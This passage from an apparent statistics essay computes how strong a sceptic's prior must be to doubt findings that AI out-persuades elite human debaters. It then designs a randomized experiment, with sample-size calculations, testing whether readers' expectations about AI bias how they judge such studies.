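Suppose that a sceptic's prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and that they were 95% sure that the true difference lay between −k and k. After the study, they combine this prior with the estimate by Bayes' rule. Their new 95% interval will still include zero if k is no larger than

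k = (U − L)² / (4 × √(L × U))

where L and U are the lower and upper ends of the study's 95% confidence interval, both above zero. For the AI's lead over elite debaters, L is 3.1 and U is 6.1, so k is 9 / (4 × 4.35), or about 0.5 pp.

| Result | Estimate and 95% interval | Largest k that leaves zero possible |
|---|---|---|
| AI's lead over elite debaters | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) | 0.5 pp |
| AI's lead over all human persuaders at the follow-up | 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) | 0.8 pp |
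| Invented study with 500 people per group | 4 pp (0.9 to 7.1) | 3.8 pp |

A sceptic could remain unsure whether AI had any lead over the debaters only if they had been 95% certain beforehand that the difference was at most half a percentage point either way. The studies pooled by Hölbling and colleagues varied far too much to justify that certainty. But the invented study would leave a sceptic unsure even with a much wider prior, from −3.8 to 3.8 percentage points.

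This calculation assumes that the study's design didn't bias the result. A reader who thinks the design could have pushed the result up or down with a standard deviation of 2.2 pp or more can no longer rule out a lead of zero over debaters, even with no prior opinion. A sceptic can therefore defend their view much better by finding a flaw that could plausibly cause an error of that size than by saying that they never expected AI to win.

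### A direct test on readers

Researchers could test whether expectations about AI change how people judge a study of AI persuasion by randomly assigning both the expectation and the study's result.

Each reader would first see one of two short introductions. One would raise expectations of AI, for example by quoting Altman's prediction. The other would lower them, for example by describing the meta-analysis that found no average difference between models and humans. Both should be true and equally long, and neither should discuss how to run a good study. The researchers should use a separate group to check that the introductions change what people expect, because asking the readers themselves might make them commit to a prediction.

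Next, everyone would read a one-page summary of a persuasion experiment. Half would read that AI was more persuasive and half that humans were, but the methods and the size of the difference would be the same in both versions. The readers would then say whether the study was good enough to rely on. At least one version would have to be fictional, so the researchers should tell the readers this at the end.

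The table shows a possible outcome, with invented figures for the share of readers who say yes.

| | AI ahead | Humans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction that raises expectations of AI | 55% | 50% |
| Introduction that lowers expectations of AI | 50% | 55% |

Readers with high expectations approve of the study 5 pp more often when AI is ahead, and readers with low expectations approve of it 5 pp less often. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 5 − (−5) = 10 pp, and it measures how much expectations change readers' response to the result. A general liking for AI victories, on its own, would raise both figures in the first column equally and leave the interaction at zero.

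The number of readers needed follows from the standard error. When about half of the readers say yes, the variance of the share in a cell with n readers is 0.25 / n. The interaction combines four such shares, so its variance is 1 / n and its standard error is 1 / √n. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80%). This gives

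n = (2.8 / 0.10)²

which is about 780 readers per cell, or 3,140 in all when calculated without rounding. An experiment that only had to detect a 10 pp difference between the two columns would need a quarter as many. An interaction of 5 pp would need four times as many, about 12,560.

A rating from 1 to 7 would carry more information than a yes or no. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, as in Drummond and Fischhoff's experiments, a study with the same 3,140 readers could detect an interaction of about 0.24 points. Drummond and Fischhoff found that their instructions reduced bias by almost twice that much.

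An interaction would show that expectations affect how readers judge the study, but not that readers are biased, because unbiased readers who follow Bayes' rule would also produce an interaction. In the earlier example of sound and unsound studies, suppose that one introduction leaves readers 60% sure that AI has a real advantage and the other leaves them 40% sure. The table shows the probability they should then assign to the study being sound.

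| Belief in an AI advantage before the result | If AI wins | If AI does not win |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 40% | 65% | 74% |

Perfectly rational readers would produce an interaction of between 14 and 15 points in these probabilities. An observed interaction of 10 would not be evidence of bias if the introductions changed expectations as much as assumed here. If they moved belief in an AI advantage by only a few points, the same interaction would be much harder to defend as rational.

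The experiment can better separate the two explanations if readers also answer questions about facts that don't depend on the result, such as whether the summary said that partners were assigned at random. A reader with low expectations may reasonably doubt a study in which AI wins, but should not be more likely to forget that it was randomised.

The same design could test the remedies. Half the readers could rate the methods before seeing the result, or consider the opposite result before giving their judgement. Detecting a 10-percentage-point reduction in the interaction would require about 1,570 readers in each of eight groups, again 12,560 in all.

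Members of the public are easy to recruit online in large numbers, but researchers and peer reviewers are not. Koehler's survey of parapsychologists and sceptics drew about 113 replies. A study with that many people split across four conditions could reliably detect an interaction in a yes-or-no judgement only if it exceeded 50 percentage points. A test on experts would need a finer scale and several summaries per person, and the experts might then guess its purpose.
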